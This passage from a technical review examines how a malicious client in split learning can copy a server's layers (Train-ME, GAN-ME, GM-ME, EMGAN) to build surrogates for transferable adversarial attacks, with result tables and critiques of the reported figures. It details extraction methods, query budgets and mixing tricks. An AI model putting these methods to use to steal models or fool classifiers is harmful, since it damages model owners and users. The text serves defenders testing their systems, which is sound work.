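When the model is training from scratch, such examples become outdated. Li and colleagues observed this with artificial inputs that they had adjusted until the victim's loss was small. An input from an earlier epoch could have a large loss in the final model because the server's layers had changed since then.

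The client can keep the gradients it received near the end of training, but each was computed for one image. The client can use that gradient for a single FGSM step on the same image, but not for a second step or a new image. With a surrogate, the client can compute gradients for any image as many times as it likes, without the server observing it.

### Smooth surrogates work better

Attacks also transfer between models that share no parameters, and researchers have several explanations. These explanations matter here because the client has to train its version of the server's five layers separately, from whatever data and gradients it has.

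The oldest explanation comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that networks behave almost linearly over short distances. If so, an adversarial perturbation lines up with the model's weights, so models that learn similar weights for the same task are vulnerable to the same perturbation. Recent papers still start from this idea. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) links transfer to alignment with weight vectors and to model complexity, and *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) argues that attacks built on neural networks also transfer to classifiers with hand-designed features.

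Demontis and colleagues made this idea measurable. In one experiment, they trained classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines. The surrogates and victims learned from separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker made no queries. The models included linear classifiers, support vector machines and small neural networks. Each had a heavily regularised version, which learns a smoother function, and a lightly regularised version.

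As the formula predicts, when the cosine between the surrogate's and victim's gradients was higher, the perturbations built on the two models were more alike, and the transferred attack came closer to the white-box attack in the errors it caused. Smoother surrogates also gave attacks that transferred better on average. This held even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training images, and the main findings also held for Android malware.

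They attribute the advantage of smooth models to lower variance. If retraining a surrogate on a fresh sample of similar data changes its loss surface a lot, an attack on it may exploit a feature of that surface that the victim's lacks. They measured this variance by training on ten different samples, and the surrogates whose loss varied most were the least effective. They warn that complexity is comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm, so the result cannot be used to rank a neural network against a support vector machine.

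An attack computed on a smooth surrogate can occasionally work better than one computed with the victim's own gradient. Demontis and colleagues saw this with attacks on training data, and cite a similar finding for adversarial examples. This is consistent with the white-box bound, which covers only the linear approximation. When the victim's loss surface is bumpy, an attacker who follows its gradient can get stuck in a poor local optimum that an attacker using a smoother surrogate avoids.

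Newer evidence on larger models supports this. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 image classifiers as surrogates, some with ordinary training and some with adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples as well as clean images. Attacks made on the adversarially trained surrogates consistently transferred better. This is what Demontis and colleagues would expect if adversarial training smooths the loss surface.

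A malicious client's highest-fidelity surrogate may therefore not be its best one for building attacks. Li and colleagues tested transfer only with surrogates from their simplest method, which trains on real images with the ordinary loss. A client that also made its surrogate smoother might achieve a higher transfer rate, so a low rate for an ordinary surrogate is not a safe upper limit.

An owner testing a defence can check alignment directly, without simulating an attack, by training a surrogate as the attacker would and comparing its gradients with the real model's on a set of test images. The attacker can't compute the cosine after training because doing so requires gᵥ. The owner should also report the size of the victim's gradients, since the cosine alone does not show how much damage an aligned attack would do.

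### Decision boundaries that lie close together

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, asked how many directions lead to an adversarial example. They started from the geometric result that up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions (rounded down, and capped at the dimension of the space) can all have a cosine of at least α with a given gradient. If a cosine of 0.2 is enough to fool a model, there are 25 such directions. An attacker with a large ε can therefore misestimate the gradient in many ways and still succeed.

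On handwritten digits, with two fully connected networks, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled the source model, and about 25 of these also fooled the target. Random perturbations drawn from the space spanned by these directions fooled the source 99 per cent of the time and the target 89 per cent. With two convolutional networks, which are closer to VGG-11, only about 2 of 15 directions transferred, and random perturbations drawn the same way fooled the target 63 per cent of the time.

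Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the boundaries. In an adversarial direction, the source network's boundary was an average of 1.64 from a digit, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 from the source's. A perturbation of about 2 would typically cross both, and the attack allowed up to 5. Adversarial training of the target roughly doubled the gap to 0.63, still far too little to stop the attack. This fits the two-dimensional example, where a larger ε makes up for a worse surrogate.

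Two accurate models can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples without being vulnerable to the same ones. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a linear and a quadratic model trained to tell threes from sevens. At first, attacks transferred between the models more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers then changed two pixels at the centre of each image, so that the pair had opposite signs in every three and matching signs in every seven. The quadratic model can multiply the two pixels to tell the digits apart, but the linear model cannot use them. Both models were still easy to fool, but adversarial examples made for one no longer worked on the other.

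Transfer can also be low without an artificial signal. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested adversarial examples built against each of eight models on the others. The transfer rate between one pair was 0.6 per cent. The paper counts every error on the altered inputs as a transfer, including any that the model would have made anyway, so the true rate may be even lower.

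Neither case is much reassurance to someone defending a split model. Tramèr and colleagues note that an attacker who can steal a close enough approximation of the victim can exploit any weakness the victim has to white-box attacks. Attacks did not transfer between the quadratic and linear models because the two relied on different features of the image, whereas the malicious client's surrogate begins with the features that the victim's own first six layers compute.

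### Features that separate models learn

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that models have similar decision boundaries because of the data they are trained on. In the paper, a feature is useful if it correlates with the true label, and robust if it still does after the worst perturbation within the allowed limit. Some useful features are not robust. They help to classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse them with a change too small for people to notice. Models trained for accuracy learn both robust and non-robust features. Two models trained on similar data will tend to learn the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses them should fool both.

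The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary model assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, every picture in the new set looks mislabelled. A new model trained on this set reached 63.3 per cent accuracy on normal images with their true labels when the new classes were picked at random, and 43.7 per cent when each new class depended on the old one. Ordinary training reached 95.3 per cent, and guessing would give 10 per cent. The perturbations must have contained information about the new classes that a second model could learn and use.

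"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained five architectures on images that had been altered and relabelled using one network, ResNet-50. The architectures that did better on normal test images were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Shared features would produce this result, but the evidence is only a correlation across a small sample of five architectures.

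Other researchers examined these claims in the journal *Distill*. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that even those who began as sceptics could not refute the experiments, and ended up replicating and extending them. But Ilyas and colleagues report that Goh found a small amount of robust signal in the randomly relabelled set, which could account for some of its accuracy. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features, as well as perturbations designed not to transfer. A model trained on those perturbations did not learn to classify well. Shared features are therefore a good explanation of transfer, but they do not explain every adversarial example.

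In the 2025 result, adversarially trained surrogates were a better base for attacks. This is hard to explain by non-robust features alone, because adversarial training discourages a model from using them. Perhaps an attacker has to disturb robust features to fool a robust surrogate, and nearly every model uses those. Transfer would then have more than one cause.

Models that share features can still make different mistakes. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) cites work by Waseda and colleagues that uses the theory to explain why one adversarial example can make two models give different wrong labels. This matters little for an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label, but a targeted attack needs a particular one. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports that untargeted examples transferred much more readily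 than targeted ones between large image classifiers. In that work, the source and target were separate models. The measured rates for split models do not follow this pattern, perhaps because the surrogate is much closer to the victim.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a newer explanation, based on the network's internals rather than the data. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Overlapping features interfere slightly, and an attacker can change many of them at once so that the interference adds up. In toy models, more overlap made the model easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. Gorton and Lewis think this interference might be the main cause of adversarial examples, but their three main experiments test the robustness of a single model, not whether attacks transfer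 to another. They also note that the field has no agreed explanation for adversarial examples.

The disagreement is mostly about models trained separately. The malicious client already has a copy of the victim's first six layers, so its surrogate shares whatever features those layers have learned, robust or not. The surrogate's last five layers may still weigh those features differently from the server's, depending on how well the client can copy the server's layers.

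## Testing how well the server's layers can be copied when they barely change

The server's layers are easiest to copy during fine-tuning, when the server returns nearly the same gradient for an activation in the last epoch as in the first. A client can then fit a surrogate to all the gradients it has collected, as if they came from one function.

Li and colleagues tested this case in 2023 on a VGG-11 model that they had already trained to 91.89 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Depending on the method, the attacker had up to 100,000 gradient queries or 1,000 of the training images. They varied N, the number of layers on the server, from 2 to 8.

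### Open prediction queries make copying easy

They first checked what would happen if the server answered prediction queries. In the running example, the client could pass any image through its own six layers, ask the server for the prediction, and train five new layers to produce the same answer. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the server labeling as many examples as the client wants.

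They tried three published extraction methods. CopyCat CNN and a version of Knockoff Nets both send the victim model natural images from another dataset, in this case CIFAR-100, and train a surrogate on its outputs. The images' original labels are ignored, so the two datasets don't need to share classes. Both methods produced very accurate surrogates, even at large N. The third method, data-free model extraction, replaces natural images with artificial inputs from a generator network and trains the surrogate to match the victim's class scores on them. With two million queries, it copied the model accurately at N = 5, and copying only the server's part was much easier than copying the whole network.

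Withholding predictions blocks these methods, but gradients can also reveal a lot about a model. If a model computes w · x, its gradient with respect to x is w, so one query reveals all the weights. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) describes an experiment by Milli and colleagues on a small network for handwritten digits. A copy reached 95 per cent accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that a service that returns gradients can give an attacker nearly as much information as white-box access, even if it hides its parameters. However, their review excludes gradients sent during distributed training, and the attacker in the experiment also received the model's output values, which a split server can withhold.

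Most research on model extraction studies attackers who use the model's predictions. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) lists 44 earlier papers on copying image classifiers, and the attacker works from gradients alone in only one of them.

### Methods for a client without training images

In all five of Li and colleagues' methods, the attacker builds the surrogate by copying the client-side layers, attaching randomly initialised layers in place of the server's, and training the new layers. The methods differ in the examples they train on and in what the surrogate has to match.

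In **Craft-ME**, the client starts with random noise and a chosen label. It uses 20 or 50 gradient queries to adjust the noise until the victim's loss for that label is small, much like a targeted attack with no limit on ε. It repeats this for every class, then trains the surrogate on these images with the cross-entropy loss. The method relies on the assumption that inputs the victim classifies confidently are good training examples, but they probably reveal less about the decision boundary because the adjustment pushes them away from it.

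**GAN-ME** trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers and a label into an image. The client uses gradient queries to train the generator to produce images with a small loss, and can then generate as many examples as the surrogate needs. Unlike a standard generative adversarial network (GAN), GAN-ME doesn't train a second network against the generator. The generator's images never looked natural. It also tended to produce nearly the same image every time for a given label, so Li and colleagues added a term that rewards variety.

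**GM-ME**, short for gradient matching, needs natural images from a similar dataset. The client sends each image's activation with several different labels and trains the surrogate to produce the same gradients as the victim. If C stands for the client-side layers, and fᵥ and fₛ for the server's layers and the surrogate's version of them, the loss for one image x and label y is

ℒ_GM = ‖∇ₓℒ(fₛ(C(x)), y) − ∇ₓℒ(fᵥ(C(x)), y)‖²

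The expression inside the bars is gₛ − gᵥ, the difference between the two models' input gradients. GM-ME therefore trains directly for gradient agreement, which makes adversarial examples transfer. The other methods can only produce this agreement as a side effect.

Sending several labels helps because the gradient is tiny when the model is already sure of the submitted label. If the model gives a class a probability of 0.99, submitting that class as the label produces a gradient with respect to the class scores in which no entry exceeds 0.01 in size. With any other label, one entry is close to −1.

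### Methods for a client with training images

**Train-ME** trains the surrogate's new layers on real images with their true labels, using the cross-entropy loss and no gradient queries. *HASSLE* (2025) describes a similar attack by Fu and colleagues on vertical federated learning, where the parties hold different features of the same records. In that attack, the attacker uses the layers it already has and some labelled data to train a surrogate for the missing top layers.

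**SoftTrain-ME** adds soft labels, which spread some of the target probability over the wrong classes. The client queries each image with all ten labels and calculates

qₖ = (1 − α) · cos(eₖ, e_c) / Σ (cos(eₘ, e_c) + 1)

Here eₖ is the gradient for a wrong label k, e_c is the gradient for the true label c, and the sum runs over all wrong labels m. Li and colleagues set α to 0.9. A wrong label gets more weight if its gradient points in a similar direction to the true label's.

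This rule can produce poor soft labels when the gradients come from the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model with three classes gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.08 and 0.02. For gradients with respect to the class scores, the cosine with the true label's gradient is −0.98 for the more likely wrong class and −0.60 for the less likely one. The printed formula therefore gives both wrong classes negative soft labels, with the lower label going to the more likely class. The soft labels in the experiments may have been better, because angles can change as the gradients pass back through the network and the code may differ from the printed formula.

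Li and colleagues compared the five methods with a **naive baseline**, which trains all eleven layers from scratch on the same 1,000 images. The baseline uses neither the client-side layers nor the gradients, so comparing it with Train-ME shows how much having the client's layers helps.

### Results with a nearly fixed server

Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then fidelity, both in per cent.

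| Method | What the attacker uses | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | Noise, gradients | 91.64 / 98.23 | 83.46 / 86.32 | 35.48 / 36.11 |
| GAN-ME | Noise, gradients | 91.86 / 98.42 | 84.93 / 87.49 | 18.82 / 18.62 |
| GM-ME | Similar images, gradients | 92.02 / 99.87 | 80.28 / 84.33 | 12.45 / 12.63 |
| Train-ME | 1,000 training images | 92.05 / 99.29 | 90.82 / 94.84 | 70.28 / 71.79 |
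| SoftTrain-ME | 1,000 training images, gradients | 91.99 / 99.10 | 90.48 / 94.67 | 71.32 / 72.45 |
| Naive baseline | 1,000 training images, no client-side layers | 49.64 / 50.62 | 49.64 / 50.62 | 49.64 / 50.62 |

At N = 2, the server has only the last two fully connected layers, and every method except the baseline copies them almost perfectly. Three surrogates score higher than the victim, by at most 16 images out of 10,000.

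At N = 8, the client has only three convolutional layers. GM-ME does little better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing, and the other two methods without training images also fail. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger number of unknown parameters and the more complicated inputs to the missing layers.

The Train-ME result matters most for anyone defending a split model, because at N = 5 the attack reaches 90.82 per cent accuracy and 94.84 per cent fidelity without gradient queries. Rationing gradients or blocking suspicious queries would not affect it. Its 41-point lead over the naive baseline comes from the client's six layers, which were trained on the whole training set, so the attacker benefits from images it has never seen. Even at N = 8, the client's three layers add about 20 points.

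Train-ME also reproduces many of the victim's mistakes, even without access to the victim's predictions. The two models agree on 94.84 per cent of test images, and both can be right on at most 90.82 per cent. If both figures come from the same surrogate, the models give the same wrong label on at least 4 per cent of the images. The victim is wrong on about 8 per cent, so the surrogate repeats at least about half of its mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues found that black-box copies reproduced the victim's correct labels much better than its incorrect ones. The surrogate may repeat so many mistakes here because it shares the victim's first six layers.

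### How much the gradients add

Oksuz and colleagues recommend measuring how much an extra source of information helps an attacker by comparing the same attacker with and without it. Comparing SoftTrain-ME with Train-ME comes close to this, although Li and colleagues turned off data augmentation, such as flipping and rotating the images, when training on soft labels. Adding gradients lowered accuracy by 0.34 points at N = 5 and raised it by 1.04 points at N = 8, so gradients gave a client with real images almost no benefit.

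This may be due more to SoftTrain-ME than to the gradients. SoftTrain-ME only approximates the class probabilities, which an attacker can usually recover from the ten gradients. In Oliynyk and colleagues' review, every paper that made the comparison found that attackers did better with probabilities than with labels alone. An attacker who solved for the probabilities might therefore beat Train-ME, so an owner should not treat 90.82 per cent as the upper limit at N = 5.

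The gradients make the attack possible for a client without training images. Craft-ME and GAN-ME start from noise and reach about 84 per cent at N = 5.

Computing time would deter few attackers. On a single RTX 3090 graphics card, with N = 8, Train-ME took about five minutes in total and Craft-ME about twelve. GM-ME took an hour and a half, because training on a difference between gradients requires second derivatives.

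### Smaller query budgets

Cutting the gradient queries from 100,000 to 10,000 at N = 5 lowered accuracy from 84.93 to 80.57 per cent for GAN-ME, from 83.46 to 76.67 for Craft-ME, and from 80.28 to 65.77 for GM-ME. SoftTrain-ME did not get worse, presumably because 1,000 images with ten labels each need only 10,000 queries.

Craft-ME did better with 20 adjustment steps per image than with 50. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the same query budget then produces more images. They also report that Craft-ME and GM-ME still succeeded with 1,000 or 10,000 queries when N was below 4. At 20 steps each, 1,000 queries produce 50 images, or five per class. GAN-ME was less reliable with so few queries because its generator requires many updates. A query limit therefore offers little protection unless the server has kept enough layers.

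### A wrong guess about the architecture

Li and colleagues tested how much it matters that the attacker knows the server's architecture. They gave the surrogate one more or one fewer fully connected layer than the server's model, or made its layers twice or half as wide. The table shows accuracy in per cent at N = 5 with a budget of 10,000 gradient queries.

| Method | Correct architecture | One layer more | One layer fewer | Twice as wide | Half as wide |
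|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | 76.67 | 75.05 | 77.90 | 79.00 | 74.86 |
| GAN-ME | 80.57 | 75.95 | 76.66 | 74.27 | 65.69 |
| GM-ME | 65.77 | 11.41 | 18.04 | 14.77 | 14.42 |
| Train-ME | 90.82 | 90.33 | 90.76 | 90.72 | 90.10 |
| SoftTrain-ME | 90.57 | 90.43 | 90.66 | 90.62 | 90.10 |

Any wrong architecture makes GM-ME fail, but none lowers Train-ME's score by even one point. This is probably because networks with different structures can easily learn to give the same labels but less easily learn to produce the same gradients. However, GM-ME already performed poorly at this query budget, and a wrong guess might hurt it less with 100,000 queries.

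All four variants are closely related to the real architecture, so the test does not cover a client that guesses the wrong family of network. Oliynyk and colleagues provide some evidence on that case. They trained surrogates in 180 configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 models, using only predicted labels, and mixed two families of network. They conclude that the attacker should choose an architecture to suit the complexity of the data and need not match the victim's. An owner can stop GM-ME by keeping the architecture secret, but secrecy will do little against Train-ME. *TEESlice* (2024), a defence for models stored on users' devices, assumes that attackers can work out the architecture, or an equivalent one, from the exposed layers and the model's answers.

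### Data from only a few classes

Li and colleagues also tested Train-ME with an attacker who had images from only some of the ten classes. At N = 5, they report 88.90 per cent accuracy with five classes, 79.30 with two and 46.75 with one.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the description. Train-ME learns from true labels alone, so a surrogate trained only on cats and dogs never learns to predict any other class. On a balanced test set it should get at most about 20 per cent right, or about 10 per cent if it was trained on one class. The CIFAR-100 results have the same problem, with 29.65 per cent reported for five classes out of a hundred. By contrast, *EMGAN* reports 19.49 per cent for an attacker with 50 images from two classes when training from scratch, just under the expected limit. The 2023 attacker may have had more varied data than the paper describes.

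Until this is resolved, it is safer to conclude that accuracy falls as classes go missing, without using the 2023 figures to estimate by how much. A client that lacks some classes would need another source of examples for them.

### Other datasets and networks

With 1,000 training images at N = 5, Train-ME came very close to the victim's accuracy on two sets of simple greyscale images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On CIFAR-100, it fell more than 20 points short. Li and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the dataset, but the attacker also had only about ten images per class, compared with a hundred on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they tested MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, and gave the attacker 2 or 20 per cent of the training data. A gap of 10 points remained at N = 2.

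The methods that need no training images varied more. The table shows the accuracy (%) at N = 5 with 100,000 queries. FEMNIST contains handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes.

| Network and dataset | Victim | Craft-ME | GAN-ME | GM-ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 91.89 | 83.46 | 84.93 | 80.28 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 68.64 | 15.40 | 6.69 | 1.28 |
| VGG-11, FEMNIST | 74.62 | 40.50 | 4.02 | 3.78 |
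| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 93.82 | 61.08 | 57.61 | 91.86 |

With more classes, all three methods do much worse. GM-ME copied the CIFAR-100 model almost perfectly at N = 3, with 68.40 per cent accuracy, but did no better than guessing at N = 5. On MobileNetV2, it lost only 2 points at N = 5, while the other two lost more than 30. Li and colleagues count 20 layers or layer-like blocks in MobileNetV2, so five are a smaller share of the network than in VGG-11, but this does not explain why only GM-ME stayed accurate. An owner who tests one of these methods on one network therefore learns little about how the others would do on a different one.

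SoftTrain-ME also did best on FEMNIST, reaching 74.46 per cent at N = 5, compared with 67.70 for Train-ME. Its advantage was larger in accuracy than in fidelity at every cut tested, so the soft labels may have helped more by discouraging overconfidence than by making the surrogate more like the victim.

Other networks were harder to copy than VGG-11. With the same proportion of layers on the server (five out of eleven), Train-ME was much less effective against ResNet-20, whose shortcut connections let signals skip layers. Each architecture therefore needs its own test of how many server layers protect it.

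### What newer work adds

Work from 2025 has mostly tested related settings instead of repeating the split experiment. *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (Ahamed, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 paper but studies an outsider who copies a federated model through an open prediction interface. The target was a ResNet trained on half of CIFAR-10 with five clients, which reached 81.05 per cent accuracy. The attacker used images from the other half as queries. With 5,000 queries, a surrogate trained from scratch reached 52.55 per cent accuracy, and one that started from a pre-trained network reached 67.27 per cent. With 25,000 queries, the figures rose to 68.07 and 75.61 per cent.

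The 2023 tests missed the benefit of pre-training because they always started the surrogate's server layers from random values. Many fine-tuning projects begin with a public model, which a malicious client can download. If the server's layers barely change during fine-tuning, the client then already has a close approximation of them. It makes sense to assume that the client doesn't know the server's parameters only if the starting model is private. The model can be private, for example, in the arrangement that *PrivTune* (2025) describes, where a provider puts the first layers of its own language model on a user's device and keeps the rest.

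An attacker without real images also has better options now than in 2023. Oliynyk and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to make pictures resembling the victim's data, and had the victim label them. They report that this worked with fewer queries than the victim had training images, whereas earlier data-free attacks usually needed millions. A client in split training gets no predicted labels, but it would normally know the class names, so it could generate pictures of each class and run Train-ME on them. Li and colleagues did not test this. If it works, an attacker's lack of training images would protect the owner much less than the results for noise suggest.

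Later work on split fine-tuning also covers attacks by the server on the client. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, describes active attacks in which a malicious server alters the gradients it returns to reconstruct a client's private data. The 2023 experiments remain the main direct evidence on clients copying the server's layers during fine-tuning.

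## Testing the same threat when the model is trained from scratch

When training starts from random parameters, the server's layers keep changing until the last epoch, so the gradients a client collected earlier come from outdated versions of the model. In the 2023 tests at N = 5, this more than halved the accuracy of GAN-ME, the attack that trains a generator from noise. Training from scratch therefore seemed to offer some protection, at least against clients without data. A year later, largely the same researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy, mainly by letting the attacker start earlier.

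### Why old gradients mislead

Suppose the server had only one layer, which multiplies the activation by a matrix W to get the class scores. With softmax and cross-entropy, it would return

∇ₐℒ = Wᵀ(p − e)

Here p is the list of class probabilities, and e is a list with a 1 for the submitted label and a 0 for every other class. Training changes both W and p. At the start, a ten-class model gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the true label's entry in p − e is about −0.9. Once the model gives the true class a probability of 0.99, that entry is −0.01. The same image and label now produce a gradient that is roughly 90 times smaller, if W has stayed about the same size, and that probably points in a different direction.

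Training from scratch directly weakens attacks that match gradients. GM-ME penalises the squared difference between the surrogate's gradients and the victim's, so a 10 per cent error on the early gradient would count about 8,000 times as much as a 10 per cent error on the late one. The surrogate would therefore mostly fit the early version of the server, which is furthest from the finished model. Craft-ME and GAN-ME also become less effective, because the server keeps changing after they design their artificial inputs.

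Li and colleagues found that, in a real network, the mean and standard deviation of the gradients for the same input differed drastically from one epoch to another. They call this the inconsistent gradient problem and blame it for the failure of the earlier gradient attacks.

### The attacker's queries also train the victim

Every gradient query is also a training step, so an attacker who sends noise with arbitrary labels trains the model to classify noise and makes it worse at classifying photographs. This is why the malicious inputs in the 2023 tests lowered the victim's accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

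Training from scratch also makes it harder for the attacker to judge its artificial images. With a fixed server, the loss on an image falls only if the image changes. During training, the loss can also fall because the server has learned the label the attacker gave the image, so a small loss is weaker evidence that the image resembles real members of that class.

An owner who sees a final accuracy 2 points below expectations may not suspect an attack. Without a comparable run that had no attacker, the owner could just as easily blame poor data or badly chosen settings.

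### Images mattered more than gradients in 2023

GAN-ME reached 40.03 per cent accuracy against the changing model at N = 5, compared with 84.93 per cent against the nearly fixed one. Train-ME, which makes no gradient queries and so is not affected by old gradients, still reached 89.86 per cent. The 2023 paper's text also gives a figure of about 86 per cent at N = 5, but its table lists that figure for N = 2.

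Train-ME's score is not directly comparable with the 90.82 per cent it reached in fine-tuning, because the attacker had 5,000 images when the model was trained from scratch and only 1,000 in fine-tuning. Even so, the changing server protected the owner only from clients without useful images, which ordinary participants have.

Train-ME still works with far fewer images, though less well. It reached 71.71 per cent when Li and colleagues gave it 50 CIFAR-10 images, a thousandth of the training set.

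### How EMGAN uses a changing server

EMGAN, short for Early-Mix-GAN, is the attack that Li and colleagues published in March 2024 in the proceedings of the AAAI conference. It trains the surrogate alongside the victim. In each training step, the attacker does the following:

1. It uses a generator to make artificial images for chosen labels, and mixes some of them with other images.
2. It runs the batch through the current client-side layers and trains the surrogate's five layers on the resulting activations, using the cross-entropy loss and the chosen labels.
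3. It sends the same activations and labels to the server, which treats them as an ordinary training batch.
4. It carries the returned gradient back through the client-side layers to the generator, and adjusts the generator to reduce the server's loss.

Gradients only guide the generator, and the surrogate doesn't have to reproduce them, so an outdated gradient at worst leads to a few unhelpful images. The attacker also leaves the client-side layers out of the surrogate's training so that they don't drift away from the victim's.

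The most important change is to start training the surrogate early. In the 2023 attacks, the client trained its surrogate only after the victim had finished, on the latest artificial images, which were all much alike. In EMGAN, the surrogate trains on images from every stage of the process. Li and colleagues compared surrogates that started at epochs 0, 50, 100 and 150. Those that started after epoch 0 improved quickly at first but levelled off at lower accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that images from early epochs are easier and prepare the surrogate for harder ones.

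That comparison does not isolate the effect of easy images. A surrogate that starts at epoch 150 has only 50 epochs to learn. If it followed the paper's learning rate schedule, its rate had also already fallen from 0.02 to 0.0008, which could by itself make accuracy level off. A surrogate that starts early may also succeed because it and the server train on the same artificial images, with the same labels and through the same client-side layers, which could lead them to learn similar functions.

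In the same experiment, an early starter that received consistent gradients learned faster than the one that received inconsistent gradients, but ended with lower accuracy. A changing server apparently helps this attack, because the generator has to keep adapting and so produces more varied images.

Within an epoch, the images for a given label were still nearly identical, as with GAN-ME. EMGAN therefore alternates among ten generators with the same design but different random starting points. The images for each label varied more throughout training than they did with a single generator.

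The last component, ProperMix, changes how the attacker combines images. The usual method, Mixup, takes a weighted average of two images:

x_mix = (1 − α)x_syn + αx_real

Here x_syn is an artificial image and x_real a real one. Averages of this kind made the attack worse, because the victim was unsure what they showed. ProperMix keeps the artificial image at full strength, adds a fainter real one, and limits every pixel to the range from −1 to 1:

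x_mix = clip(x_syn + αx_real, −1, 1)

The attacker draws α at random between 0.4 and 0.6 at each step. A client without real images adds a second artificial image instead, with α between 0.6 and 0.8.

The attacker then sends the mixture to the server, so the generator learns to make images that the victim still recognises after mixing. In the printed algorithm, the mixture keeps the label of its artificial part, while the real image comes from elsewhere in the batch and is usually of another class. The generator must therefore produce a pattern strong enough to outweigh the faint real image. The victim's predictions were more confident on these mixtures than on those from Mixup.

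### What each component adds

Li and colleagues added the components one at a time, using N = 5, five clients (including the attacker), and 200 epochs. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy as a percentage.

| Attack | 50 real images | No real images |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 71.71 (Train-ME) | 45.45 (GAN-ME) |
| + early start | 76.45 | 74.06 |
| + one generator | 79.47 | already included |
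| + ten generators | 80.53 | 75.45 |
| + ProperMix (full EMGAN) | 83.65 | 81.25 |

For the client without images, the early start accounts for 28.6 of the 35.8 points gained, or about four fifths. The 2023 result therefore mostly reflected the disadvantage of starting late. ProperMix adds another 5.8 points, and using ten generators adds only 1.4.

The victim reached 90.06 per cent in the run with 50 images and 89.18 per cent in the run with none, so the surrogates fell 6.4 and 7.9 points short. The paper gives the second gap as 11 per cent in its introduction, which does not match its table.

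EMGAN's advantage shrinks quickly as the attacker gets more images. EMGAN reached 84.35 per cent with 100 images and 85.85 with 200, compared with 80.78 and 83.35 for Train-ME. Train-ME with 200 images does almost as well as EMGAN with 50, and it needs no generator or gradient queries. Train-ME is therefore the first concern for an owner whose clients each hold thousands of labelled images.

EMGAN also needs many queries. An attacker that sends about 12,500 images per epoch, as many as each of the four honest clients, makes about 2.5 million gradient queries over 200 epochs. This is 25 times the largest budget in the fine-tuning tests, but it would not look suspicious, because each honest client makes just as many.

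### When each client has only some of the classes

Clients in a real collaboration rarely hold the same mix of data. Li and colleagues simulated this by giving each client images from a limited number of randomly chosen classes. Each cell in the next table gives the victim's accuracy and then the surrogate's, in per cent.

| Classes per client | Attacker with 50 images | Attacker without images |
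|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.66 / 19.49 | 63.25 / 65.47 |
| 4 | 84.77 / 36.17 | 77.11 / 68.89 |
| 6 | 86.22 / 51.92 | 80.54 / 73.03 |
| 8 | 87.63 / 69.64 | 85.31 / 78.14 |
| 10 | 90.06 / 83.65 | 89.18 / 81.25 |

The attacker without images does better in every row except the last. Li and colleagues call this surprising and attribute it to biased data, which arises from how their algorithm chooses labels. The version with data makes artificial images only for labels among the attacker's own photographs, while the version without data picks labels at random from all ten classes. A client with photographs of only two classes therefore never trains its surrogate on the other eight, which explains the 19.49 per cent.

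Having real images does not in itself put an attacker at a disadvantage, because a client with photographs of two classes could ignore them and run the other version, or use them and generate images of the other eight. A threat model for uneven data should therefore assume the attacker gets at least the better result in each row. For two classes per client, that means an accuracy of about 65 per cent rather than 19.

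In the two-class row, the surrogate without images even scores 2 points higher than its victim. This may be because the surrogate trains on all ten labels equally often, while the server's layers learn from imbalanced data.

The victim is also less accurate whenever the attacker has no images, by 0.9 points when every client has all ten classes and by more than 7 points when each has two or four. Artificial inputs may do more damage when the honest clients' data is uneven. But the random assignment of classes could explain part of the difference, and the table doesn't include a run without an attacker.

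### When there are more clients

Li and colleagues also raised the number of clients. Their table shows more mixed results than their statement that the attack "improves dramatically" suggests. As before, each cell has the victim's accuracy followed by the surrogate's.

| Clients | Share taking part per epoch | Epochs | Attacker with 50 images | Attacker without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 200 | 90.06 / 83.65 | 89.18 / 81.25 |
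| 10 | 0.5 | 400 | 90.51 / 87.93 | 89.58 / 79.37 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 800 | 90.64 / 87.76 | 91.13 / 85.03 |
| 50 | 0.10 or 0.125 | 2,000 | 91.25 / 87.99 | 91.30 / 87.66 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 200 | 89.11 / 78.28 | 88.33 / 76.92 |

The text gives a share of 0.10 for 50 clients, but the table gives 0.125. The text is probably right, because a share of 0.10 over 2,000 epochs gives each client 200 epochs of training, as in the other rows.

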